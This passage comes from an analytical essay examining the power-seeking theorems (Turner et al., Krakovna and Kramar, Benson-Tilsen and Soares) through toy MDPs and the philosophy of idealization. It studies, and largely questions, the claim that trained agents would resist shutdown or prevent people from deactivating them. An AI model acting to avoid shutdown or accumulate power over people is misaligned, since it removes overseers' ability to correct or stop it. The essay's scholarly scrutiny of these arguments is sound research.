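Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility depends on how many 1s there are in the regions it cares about. If there are only two regions, one with four bits that it is indifferent to and one with four 0s that it cares about, the agent burns the first four bits and uses the energy to turn the other four into 1s. If it does care about the first region, it still changes the bits there, either setting them to 1 or burning them for energy to use elsewhere.

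Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that humans live in one of the regions. They support the premise that extracting resources would be worthwhile with evidence about the target system, namely the roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight that reach each square metre of Earth each day. They offer less support for the premise that a future AI system would maximize a utility function, and they admit that literal maximization is intractable in any realistic environment. The agent in their model also stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its self-preservation only crudely.

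They acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that some actions produce resources and that the agent can use them to get a better outcome. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, don't use a separate notion of resources. They start with an MDP that has no reward function and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions someone could add.

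### The smallest case

Suppose a robot can go left or right. Going left shuts it down for ever. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can move to either of two end states, A and B, and stay there for ever. At every step, the robot collects a reward that depends on the state it is in, even if that is the shutdown state.

The reward at the start is the same either way, so we can ignore it. If we divide the remaining discounted rewards by their total weight, γ + γ² + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), the two actions are worth

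left: r_off
right: (1 − γ) r_hub + γ max(r_A, r_B)

When γ is close to 1, the single step at the hub hardly matters. Right is then optimal unless shutdown has the highest reward of the three states in which the robot can remain. If we draw all the rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, the three are equally likely to have the highest reward, so right is optimal with probability 2/3. With k end states beyond the hub, the probability is k/(k + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten end states and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

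For a smaller γ, the probability that right is optimal depends on the reward distribution. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/2 + γ/6, or 0.65 when γ = 0.9. An agent that considers only the next step is equally likely to prefer either direction, because it compares only the hub's reward with shutdown's.

None of this requires the robot to fear shutdown or be rewarded for surviving. Most reward functions also make ending up in A suboptimal, since A is only one of the three lasting states. But a robot that has gone right can still choose between A and B, while going left leaves it no further choice.

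### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they write their measure of it in capitals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let V\*_R(s, γ) be the value of an optimal policy for the reward function R, starting from state s. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. They subtract R(s) because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the remaining value into an average reward per step, as in the calculation for the robot.

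With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot can receive only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The hub has a POWER of 2/3, because the robot can choose the better of two end states there, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, which means only that the next state has at least as much POWER on average. Neither the definition nor the example involves control over people.

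The hub's POWER and the probability that right is optimal are both 2/3 here, but they measure different things. Turner and colleagues prove that an action can seek more POWER and yet be optimal less often. A layout of three rooms, x, y and z, gives the same figures as their proof. The agent can stay in any room forever or move from x to y and from y to z. It starts outside the rooms, where going north leads to x and going north-east leads to y. With γ close to 1, x has a POWER of 3/4 and y has 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But going north is optimal only if x has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, going through x delays the agent's arrival at the room with the highest reward.

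POWER also depends on D. If D always gives shutdown a reward of 1 and every other state 0, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more abstract formal treatment and concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power, which may limit how useful the idea is for prediction.

POWER assumes optimal play, so it can also exceed what anyone could achieve in practice. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so a person at the ticket counter has the POWER to win. Turner and colleagues raise this example and suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

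### What "most reward functions" means

The probability of 2/3 depends on drawing all the rewards from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues wanted a more general result, so they count permutations. To permute a reward function, we keep the same list of rewards but change which states get them. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions we can make by permuting it.

Suppose we give shutdown a reward of 1 and A and B rewards of 0, which we can write as (1, 0, 0). Moving the 1 around gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as well. Left is optimal for the first of these reward functions and right for the other two. The full orbit also includes the cases in which the 1 goes to the hub or to the starting state:

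| State with the reward of 1 | Best action, judged by long-run average reward | Best action when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Left | Left |
| A | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Right |
| Hub | Either | Right |
| Start | Either | Either |

Right is better than left for twice as many reward functions as the reverse when the criterion is long-run average reward, and for three times as many when γ = 0.9. These counts exclude reward functions for which both actions are equally good.

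Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to distributions. Permuting a distribution changes which states tend to get which rewards, and a known reward function is the special case of a distribution that is certain. For any two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the distribution, they say that f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if, in every orbit,

number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂

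For the robot, f₁ is the probability that right is optimal, and f₂ is the probability that left is optimal. The inequality must hold in every orbit, so it applies even when the starting reward function is unusual. But it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. The inequality also gives every member of an orbit equal weight.

If a distribution draws each state's reward independently and in the same way, permuting the states doesn't change it. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for the distribution itself. This connects the counting result to the probability we calculated for the robot.

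### Matching reward functions by swapping

The proof matches each reward function that makes left optimal with a different one that makes right optimal. Suppose R makes left optimal on long-run average reward because shutdown has a higher reward than both A and B. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, A has the highest reward and right becomes optimal. Swapping them back recovers R, so no two reward functions are matched with the same one. So right is optimal for at least as many members of the orbit as left is.

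This works because the set of end states to the right contains a copy of the set to the left. The copy of shutdown can be either A or B. In a larger environment, we look for a way to swap states that maps everything one action makes available onto part of what the other makes available. If one exists, the same proof works, even if nobody could compute the optimal policy for any of the reward functions.

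In the robot's case we can also swap shutdown with B, which gives a second set of matches and a ratio of two to one. Turner and colleagues asked whether more swaps always give a larger ratio. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that n swaps give a ratio of at least n to one, provided the swaps all lead to different results. They also extend the theorems to decision rules other than optimality. They illustrate the n-to-one result with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and only two make dying the best.

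The exact statement of the 2021 result depends on the discount factor, γ. One theorem concerns policies that maximize long-run average reward, the limiting case as γ goes to 1. It requires only that the larger set of lasting outcomes contain a copy of the smaller and that neither set overlap with the remaining outcomes. Another result covers every value of γ, but it requires the copy to include the steps leading to each lasting outcome as well as the outcome itself.

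The robot's environment meets the first condition but not the second. After going left, the robot stays in the next state forever, and after going right, it can't stay in the hub. We can see that the second condition matters by assigning five suitable rewards, such as 1,000, 999, 990, 900 and 0, to the five states in all 120 possible ways.

| Environment | Right is better | Left is better |
|---|---|---|
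| γ close enough to 1 | 80 | 40 |
| γ = 0.5 | 50 | 70 |
| γ = 0.5, and the robot may also stay at the hub | 60 | 60 |

When γ = 0.5, the hub's reward makes up half the value of going right, so going right is a good choice only if the hub and the better end state both have fairly high rewards. The tendency therefore reverses for this orbit, even though going right still leads to more end states. If the robot can also stay at the hub, we can swap the hub with shutdown, and the second result applies. The two choices are then optimal for equally many reward functions in this orbit.

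### Shutdown as a single lasting state

The conclusion about shutdown is a special case of the theorem about average reward. If an agent can reach several states in which it could remain forever, then for most reward functions the optimal policies don't end up in any particular one of them. For example, a robot moving around a room tends not to stay forever at one spot in the middle, though it may well pass through that spot. But the robot can't leave shutdown, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

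Turner and colleagues apply this to the full game of Pac-Man, keeping its rules but dropping its usual score. If going left would immediately kill the player and going another way can lead to thousands of lasting outcomes, not going left is optimal for most reward functions.

The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot can leave the lights on or off when it shuts down, and the modeller counts these as different states. Left then leads to two lasting states, as right already does, so with independent rewards and γ close to 1 each action is optimal with probability 1/2. If the modeller ignores the lights, right is again optimal with probability 2/3.

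In a more extreme case, the state description includes a log of every command the agent issues over a fixed number of steps, even after shutdown has disconnected the agent from everything else. If the agent always has the same number of commands to choose from, left and right lead to equally many possible logs. If the rewards for different logs are also independent, neither direction has an advantage.

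It is reasonable to assume that nobody would reward a robot for commands it issues after shutdown, and this is a good reason to prefer the simpler description. But the assumption is a judgment about which reward functions people would actually use, and counting permutations was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

### Rewards that designers choose

Suppose designers write reward functions for many such robots, and the highest reward is on shutdown in 90% of them, on A in 5% and on B in 5%. With γ close to 1, right is then optimal only 10% of the time. Swapping shutdown with A gives a distribution in which A has the highest reward 90% of the time and right is optimal 95% of the time. If we swap shutdown with B instead, right is again optimal 95% of the time. The theorem still holds because two of these three distributions favour right, even though the one the designers use does not.

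Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage bad power-seeking. They may be right, but that is a separate claim about what designers can do, and counting orbit members doesn't establish it. The neglect of designers' choices is one of Thorstad's main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

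Designers' choices can also make the tendency stronger. If they always give the highest reward to finishing a task, and the robot can't finish it after shutdown, choosing right is always optimal. We can see this without a theorem about permutations because we know the reward function. The theorem is most useful when we know the environment but have no idea which reward function someone will add, which is seldom quite true of a system that people build for a purpose.

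### Assumptions of the theorems

All the 2021 theorems about optimal policies share these assumptions:

- The agent always knows which state it is in. A robot that doesn't know whether its off switch is connected is outside their scope.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and each reward depends only on the state.
- The larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller. Suppose the robot reaches the end state it chooses nine times in ten and otherwise lands in the other one. With γ close to 1 and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, right is still optimal with probability 0.63, but there is no exact copy, so the theorems don't apply.
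- Every member of an orbit counts equally.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.

The exact-copy assumption probably matters less than it seems, because a near-copy gives almost the same answer in this example. Turner and colleagues leave near-copies, partial observability and suboptimal policies to future work, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. The assumptions about counting and optimality are harder to relax because they determine what the results are about.

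### Claims that remain unproved

Turner and colleagues write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. This is a fair reading of the theorem within an MDP, provided that deactivation is a single lasting state and the agent can reach other lasting states. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1.

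Keeping options open doesn't require acquiring more and more of them. The robot keeps its options open by going through the hub, where its POWER is 2/3, and then uses one by settling in A or B, where its POWER is 1/2. A proof that an agent would acquire resources without limit would have to show that gathering more remains better than using those it has, and the theorems don't cover this.

The theorems also don't show that seeking power harms people. They cover only what the agent can do, even if the environment contains people whose options shrink as the agent's grow. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. Keeping options open can also be harmless. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves the agent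 with fewer options.

The theorems also don't show how any learning algorithm behaves. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. In a footnote to the later paper, Turner and Tadepalli add that they use "reward function" "somewhat loosely in implying that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's ...". Training a network on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward in situations unlike those in training.

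The CoinRun agent, for example, often ran past the coin, which an optimal policy for its reward function would never do. Even if we knew exactly how often designers would choose each reward function, we would have a count of optimal policies, which would not include the CoinRun agent's policy.

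## Optimality as an idealization: can it be removed?

Trained systems seldom have optimal policies, so we need to know what happens to the tendency to keep options open when we replace optimality with a more realistic assumption.

### Galilean idealization

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described what he called Galilean idealization, in which scientists simplify a model to make it tractable and can put the complications back later. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) says they simplify expecting to reach a more accurate model eventually. If the result changes only gradually as scientists restore the complications, the simplified model was roughly right.

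The ideal gas law is a standard example. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas by PV = nRT, where R is a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Van der Waals's equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant *a* measures the attraction between molecules, and *b* measures the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than 0.1% in a 25-litre container and by about 4% in a 0.25-litre one. So we know roughly when we can rely on the ideal law.

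Critics object that de-idealizing a model would require a complete description of the target, which nobody has. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, answer that a somewhat more realistic model is enough. Van der Waals's equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but we can use it to find out where the ideal gas law works. This standard is helpful for AI because we can't completely describe a large trained network, but we can ask what happens if its policy is slightly worse than optimal.

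### Idealizations that may be impossible to remove

Some idealizations seem hard to remove. Physicists represent boiling by a sharp break in a mathematical function, but the break appears only in the limit of infinitely many molecules. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes that the false assumption of infinitely many molecules is essential to the explanation. Luo and Chua side with philosophers who reply that a large finite number is enough to account for what we observe.

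Batterman and Rice (2014) argue more generally, in *Minimal Model Explanations*, that some models explain for reasons other than the features they share with real systems. For example, physicists model fluids as point particles that hop around a hexagonal grid in six directions. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces many large-scale patterns of flow. Batterman and Rice think the explanation comes from showing why the differences between such systems don't affect the large-scale pattern. Marc Lange objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) that their account risks relying on common features after all. To defend the power-seeking theorems as Batterman and Rice defend the fluid model, we would have to show that how a system chooses its actions makes no difference to whether it keeps its options open.

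Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that we often can't divide a model into an accurate core and harmless distortions. One of his examples closely parallels the theorems, because biologists also use models that assume optimal behaviour. Eiders are sea ducks that dive for mussels around the Arctic ice. Diving is most profitable when the current is slack, in the middle of their foraging cycle, but they often dive most at the beginning and end. Heath and colleagues divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps. At each step, a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice. They calculated which sequence of choices would bring in the most energy, given the current and the time a duck needs to digest its food. Their model fitted the behaviour of real eiders better than models that considered only the time available or only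 the profitability of diving.

Optimality models like this one typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and offspring exactly like their parents. Rice points out that these assumptions distort natural selection, the process that is supposed to explain the behaviour. But he thinks biologists can still learn from such a model how the behaviour depends on constraints such as digestion and the tides. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober take the more traditional view that the idealizations are harmless if correcting them would hardly change the prediction.

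Whichever view is right, the biologists had evidence that the theorems lack. They estimated energy use from earlier observations and could compare the calculated behaviour with that of real ducks. They also had a reason to expect near-optimal behaviour, since natural selection had long acted on eiders in similar conditions. That reason doesn't extend to new conditions. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, find the sea by heading for the brightest horizon, so on a developed beach they crawl towards street lamps. Training similarly gives us a reason to expect good performance in situations like those in the training data, and much less reason elsewhere.

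### Relaxing optimality at the junction

We can test the optimality assumption on the robot that chooses between going left to shutdown and going right to a hub that leads to end states A and B. Suppose again that the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that γ is close to 1, so only the long-run average reward matters. Then going left is worth r_off, and going right is worth the larger of r_A and r_B.

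Now suppose the robot accepts any choice worth within ε of the best. Going right is the only acceptable choice with probability

2/3 − ε + ε³/3

and going left is the only acceptable choice with probability (1 − ε)³/3. For the remaining reward functions, the robot may do either.

| Tolerance ε | Must go right | Must go left | Free to do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
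| 0.2 | 47% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

The tendency weakens gradually as the tolerance grows. Up to a tolerance of about 0.17, most reward functions still force the robot to go right, so the conclusion holds even if the robot goes left whenever it is free to choose. With a larger tolerance, we would have to know how the robot chooses between two acceptable options.

We can also limit how far ahead the robot plans. If it adds up the rewards of only the next T steps after its choice, it goes right with probability 2/3 − 1/(6T), which is 0.5 when T is 1, 0.58 when T is 2 and 0.65 when T is 10. In both respects optimality behaves like a Galilean idealization. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli expect that if a series of decision rules gets closer and closer to one that has the tendency, the tendency will appear after finitely many steps in the series, under mild conditions that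 they don't spell out or prove sufficient.

### Near-optimal in training

The tolerance in the table applies to the choice at the junction, but a training score is an average over many situations. Suppose the robot reaches the junction in a fraction p of its training runs, and training stops when the average score is within δ of the best. A mistake that lowers the score in those runs by some amount lowers the average by only p times that amount. So if the robot does everything else perfectly, its tolerance at the junction is δ/p.

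If δ = 0.001 and the junction occurs in one run out of a hundred, the tolerance is 0.1, which gives the second row of the table. If the junction occurs in one run out of a thousand, the tolerance is 1, and the robot may go either way under every reward function. If it never occurs, even a perfect training score does not constrain what the robot does there.

Here the idealization is no longer Galilean. If p is fixed above zero, we recover the theorem's 2/3 as the training score approaches perfect. But if the training score is fixed below perfect, we approach a case where the theorem implies nothing as junctions become rarer. Improving the training score doesn't bring us any closer to a policy that is also best in situations training never reaches.

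### Reward is not the optimization target

So far we have assumed that the robot is at least trying to collect the reward. In a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that a trained network need not be doing this, even if the training was successful. The argument depends on what reward does in common training methods. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm lets the network act and then changes its weights by

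step size × reward × ∇ log π(a|s)

where the last factor is the direction that makes the action a more probable in the situation s.

Suppose the robot goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight that starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, going right and collecting a reward of 2 raises w to 0.1 and the probability to about 0.525. A reward of 4 would have raised the probability to about 0.55. The reward's only role is to determine how much the weight changes. A reward that the robot never collects has no effect, and once training is over, engineers can delete the reward function without changing what the network does.

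Some networks may still pursue reward. A network that had learned to predict its reward and seek it would score well, so training might produce one. But we would need evidence in each case that a network pursues reward, because this doesn't follow from the training method.

A small correction such as a tolerance won't fix this problem. We allowed the robot to fall short of the best reward by ε, but still described its behaviour by a reward function we had written down. If the network pursues something else, or has no single goal, that reward function is the wrong description.

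### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli try to remove the optimality assumption entirely. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. Let S be the outcome of shutting down and L the outcomes that require staying active. The rule is retargetable from S to L if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours S into one that favours L. If n such permutations exist and always produce permitted, distinct settings, the n-to-one ratio follows as it did for optimal policies.

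The definition doesn't mention optimality, and very different rules satisfy it. Suppose the robot's three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders, as in the Pac-Man example.

| How the robot chooses an outcome | Orders favouring A or B | Orders favouring shutdown | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with probability proportional to e^utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
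| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shutdown | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last rule isn't retargetable. Even a robot that seeks the worst outcome usually stays active, because there are more ways for the worst outcome to be A or B than for it to be shutdown.

This is similar to what Luo and Chua call inter-model de-idealization, in which researchers recover a result in a different family of models instead of gradually adjusting one assumption. Their example is the singularity inside a black hole. The early solutions assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur without the symmetry, but under other conditions, such as non-negative energy density. Turner and Tadepalli similarly replace optimality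 with another condition, so we have to ask whether trained systems satisfy the new condition.

All the rules in the table choose among outcomes, which assumes that the robot can bring about whichever outcome it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a destination chosen at random. A robot that picks one of the three outcomes at random stays active two times out of three, but one that tosses a coin at the junction stays active only half the time. So the result still requires a good deal of competence, though not optimality.

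What we permute also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. Suppose four of the player's five actions lead to death at the start. If the parameter assigns values to actions, and the rule picks the action with the highest value, four times as many settings lead to death as to survival. If the parameter instead assigns values to final outcomes, most settings favour survival, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful.

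Their reinforcement-learning case uses the same game. They consider training an agent with rewards for the items it holds at the end, such as keys and swords. An older algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards could retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. They suppose that a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can get only a key, while one that leaves can also get a sword. They reason that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave.

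This argument is about an assumed algorithm, and it relies on the agent leaving whenever the sword is worth more. An optimal agent would leave in either case, since both items together are worth more than one. The swap therefore matters only for suboptimal agents, which are the ones we want to know about. We would need experiments to find out whether a real algorithm would respond to the swap in this way.

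Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people value methods that can train agents for many tasks. This seems plausible for methods based on rewards, but the range of agents a method can produce doesn't determine which kind its users will ask for. Training by imitation may not satisfy the retargetability condition, since it pushes a system towards copying what people did, however many other outcomes the system could reach.

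### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent by a reward function that may differ from the training reward. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in all the training states are optimal. In CoinRun, for example, it includes reward functions for getting the coin and others for reaching the end of the level. They assume that training picks a member of this set at random.

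They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. No state from training is reachable from there, so permuting the rewards of the new states never takes a goal out of the set. Shutdown ends everything, and the agent collects its reward only once. In other states, which Krakovna and Kramar call recurrent, the agent can keep collecting a reward. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to such a state. If shutdown is optimal, then

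r_off ≥ V × r_rec

where r_rec is the reward of the recurrent state. When V is greater than 1 and rewards aren't negative, this is possible only if shutdown has the higher reward of the two, and swapping the rewards makes continuing better. With n recurrent states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The condition on V isn't very demanding. With γ = 0.9, it holds for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

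For our robot, n is 2, so the theorem guarantees a proportion of at least 2/3. The actual proportion can be very different from this bound. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Going right gives the robot the hub's reward once and then nine times the reward of A or B, while going left gives it the shutdown reward once. Going right is better for about 99.9% of reward functions. If the rewards are instead uniform between −1 and 0, so every reward is negative, going right is better for only 3.6%, because shutdown stops the negative rewards from accumulating.

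Adding the same number to every reward reverses the conclusion here, though it would not have changed the optimal policy in the earlier version of the robot, which kept collecting a reward after shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor and a new situation cut off from the training states. The assumption of non-negative rewards seems especially hard to justify for a trained network, since nobody knows where zero would be on the scale of a learned goal.

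*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as moving the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training rather than removing it. This slightly overstates the change, because the agent in the new situation still follows an optimal policy for the goal it has learned. Krakovna and Kramar no longer assume that the agent pursues the training reward, but they do assume that it has a goal and that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

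Turner objected to the last assumption by pointing to the mouse in the maze. Most reward functions that fit the training mazes have nothing to do with cheese or the top right corner, so choosing one at random would almost never produce the mouse he and his colleagues observed. Krakovna agreed that the set of reward functions that fit the training can't be used to predict how a network will generalize, and that it's a strong assumption that the network learns a goal from this set. But she thought the set could still be used to predict a tendency to seek power.

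Her reply is reasonable if very different goals lead to the same choice about shutdown, since we could then predict what the agent will do even if we were wrong about its goal. Whether they do depends on the goals that training produces. If these are mostly about finishing a task and then stopping, they may lead the agent to choose shutdown, even though most goals in the compatible set wouldn't.

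### Turner's change of mind

Turner had defended the study of optimal policies in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo argued that the optimal policy in any environment like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. He compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which might give the same answers as skill in very simple cases but is a different thing. If he is right, we can learn less about trained agents from optimal policies than we can about real gases from the ideal gas, because an optimal policy is a different kind of thing from what a trained agent has learned.

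Turner answered that physicists who begin with a spherical cow can then ask which differences from real cows matter. He also thought that a capable agent doesn't have to be optimal to avoid shutdown. People can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying active, so a highly intelligent agent presumably could too. This is a good argument about an agent that has a goal and compares ways of achieving it, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce such an agent.

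Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" to say that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Turner called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. In the discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result, he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both of his papers.

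He still thinks the theorems are interesting results, but about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology" rather than optimal policies for a reward function. A network might contain a planner that represents possible outcomes in its own terms, scores them and picks a plan that leads to a high-scoring one. The counting argument would then apply to those scores, whatever reward the engineers had used in training.

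To apply the argument to a particular network, we would need to know that the network contains such a planner, how the planner divides up the outcomes, and which scores its training tends to produce. The argument would not apply to a network that chose each action by its resemblance to actions that had worked before, without comparing outcomes, even if that network had earned a perfect score in training.

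## Three arguments from the theorems to trained AI systems

Someone might argue that we can use the theorems to predict how a network will behave, even without looking inside it. Any such argument needs a premise linking the theorems to the network, and the accounts of Sugden, Mäki and Grüne-Yanoff lead to different premises.

It also matters what the argument is supposed to establish. Thorstad, a philosopher, finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Bostrom inferred the second from the first. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental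 Divergence*, makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which might be useful to him but isn't worth the time it would take. The word "help" also needs explaining, since Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments require an account of what it is to promote a goal.

The argument that AI could permanently end human control requires a third claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An argument about shutdown requires only the second claim, and only as it applies to staying active.

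### Arguing from a credible world

Sugden's prediction argument concludes that R occurs because F causes R in the model and F operates in the real world. Here R is shutdown avoidance and F is a pair of factors:

1. In the MDPs, agents tend to avoid shutdown because staying active leaves more outcomes within reach, and because the agents' goals vary without favouring any particular outcome.
2. Trained AI systems also have more outcomes within reach while they are active, and their goals vary in the same way.
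3. The world of the MDPs is credible, given what we believe about how AI systems come about.
4. So we have some reason to believe that trained AI systems will tend to avoid shutdown.

Premise 1 treats the variety of goals as a cause. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". Suppose the robot at the junction gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for end state A and 1 for end state B. It shuts down. Four of the six ways to assign these rewards would make it stay active, but those assignments don't affect what it does, because it pursues the rewards it has. In Schelling's model, by contrast, a coin moves because of its own preference.

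We can repair the premise by treating it as a claim about where goals come from. If a process assigns goals without favouring any outcome, most of the robots it produces will avoid shutdown. On this reading, a robot that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have swapped its values. But the theorems don't include such a process, so premise 2 has to include it.

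Thorstad objects here that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, a challenge he calls designer neutrality. His later paper gives an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, and only six of them put the highest value on helping. Nobody would conclude from this that he was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick one of the 24 at random. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent system with imperfect but reasonably good training.

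The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes ours, which many people who worry about AI deny. Tarsney gives the defender a more careful position, in which random goals represent our ignorance of the agent's goals rather than the process that produces them. His random agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, the distribution rules out no assignment, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. He adds no other conditions because he wants to describe someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals except that it has some.

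Such a person shouldn't be confident that the agent will accept shutdown. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about what training produces. If she learns that engineers trained the agent to stop when asked, she should no longer treat every rearrangement of its goals as equally likely. Tarsney accepts this. He says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, and allows that they may predictably have little interest in power.

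Premise 3 has to pass Sugden's test that a model's assumptions should fit together. The agent in the theorems always finds the best possible policy, while its goal is treated as if it were picked at random. These assumptions are logically consistent, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But Sugden also objects to agents who are hyper-rational in one context and crude in another, and here the crude part is how the agent is supposed to have come about. To build this agent, engineers would need a method that makes a system perfectly skilled in every environment without affecting what the system uses its skill for.

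In actual training, the same adjustments shape both. Even the CoinRun agent's wrong goal wasn't arbitrary, because pursuing it had earned the reward throughout training. A more credible model would include only goals that training might produce, and we would have to redo the count over those goals. Krakovna and Kramar did this, but they had to assume that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

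Thorstad raises a similar complaint, made earlier by several other critics, which he calls the wise fool problem. He objects that the agents in arguments for catastrophe are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see, or respond to, the reasons against doing so. He partly blames the use of reinforcement learning as a model, since psychologists generally think it captures only a small part of human cognition. This part of the complaint seems weak, because a reward function in an MDP can rank states for any reason, including a moral one, and many different kinds of thinking could produce the same optimal policy. Tarsney also gets related results without reinforcement learning, using decision trees in which the agent can assign any utilities to the final outcomes.

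The other part depends on whether the fool fails to understand the reasons or doesn't care about them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the system understands the reasons. But people often understand why an act is wrong and do it anyway, and an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the opportunity. Still, a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has at least had the chance to pick up human concerns, unlike a system whose goal is drawn at random.

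Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for the systems people build today, and premise 2 needs evidence that the theorems can't provide. Even if we granted both, we would have only what Sugden calls some reason to believe the conclusion.

### Arguing from an isolated mechanism

On Mäki's account, we need only find the mechanism that the theorems isolate in the system we want to know about:

1. The theorems isolate a mechanism. An agent compares the outcomes it could bring about, more of them are available while it is active, and so the outcome it values most usually requires staying active.
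2. This mechanism operates in a particular trained system.
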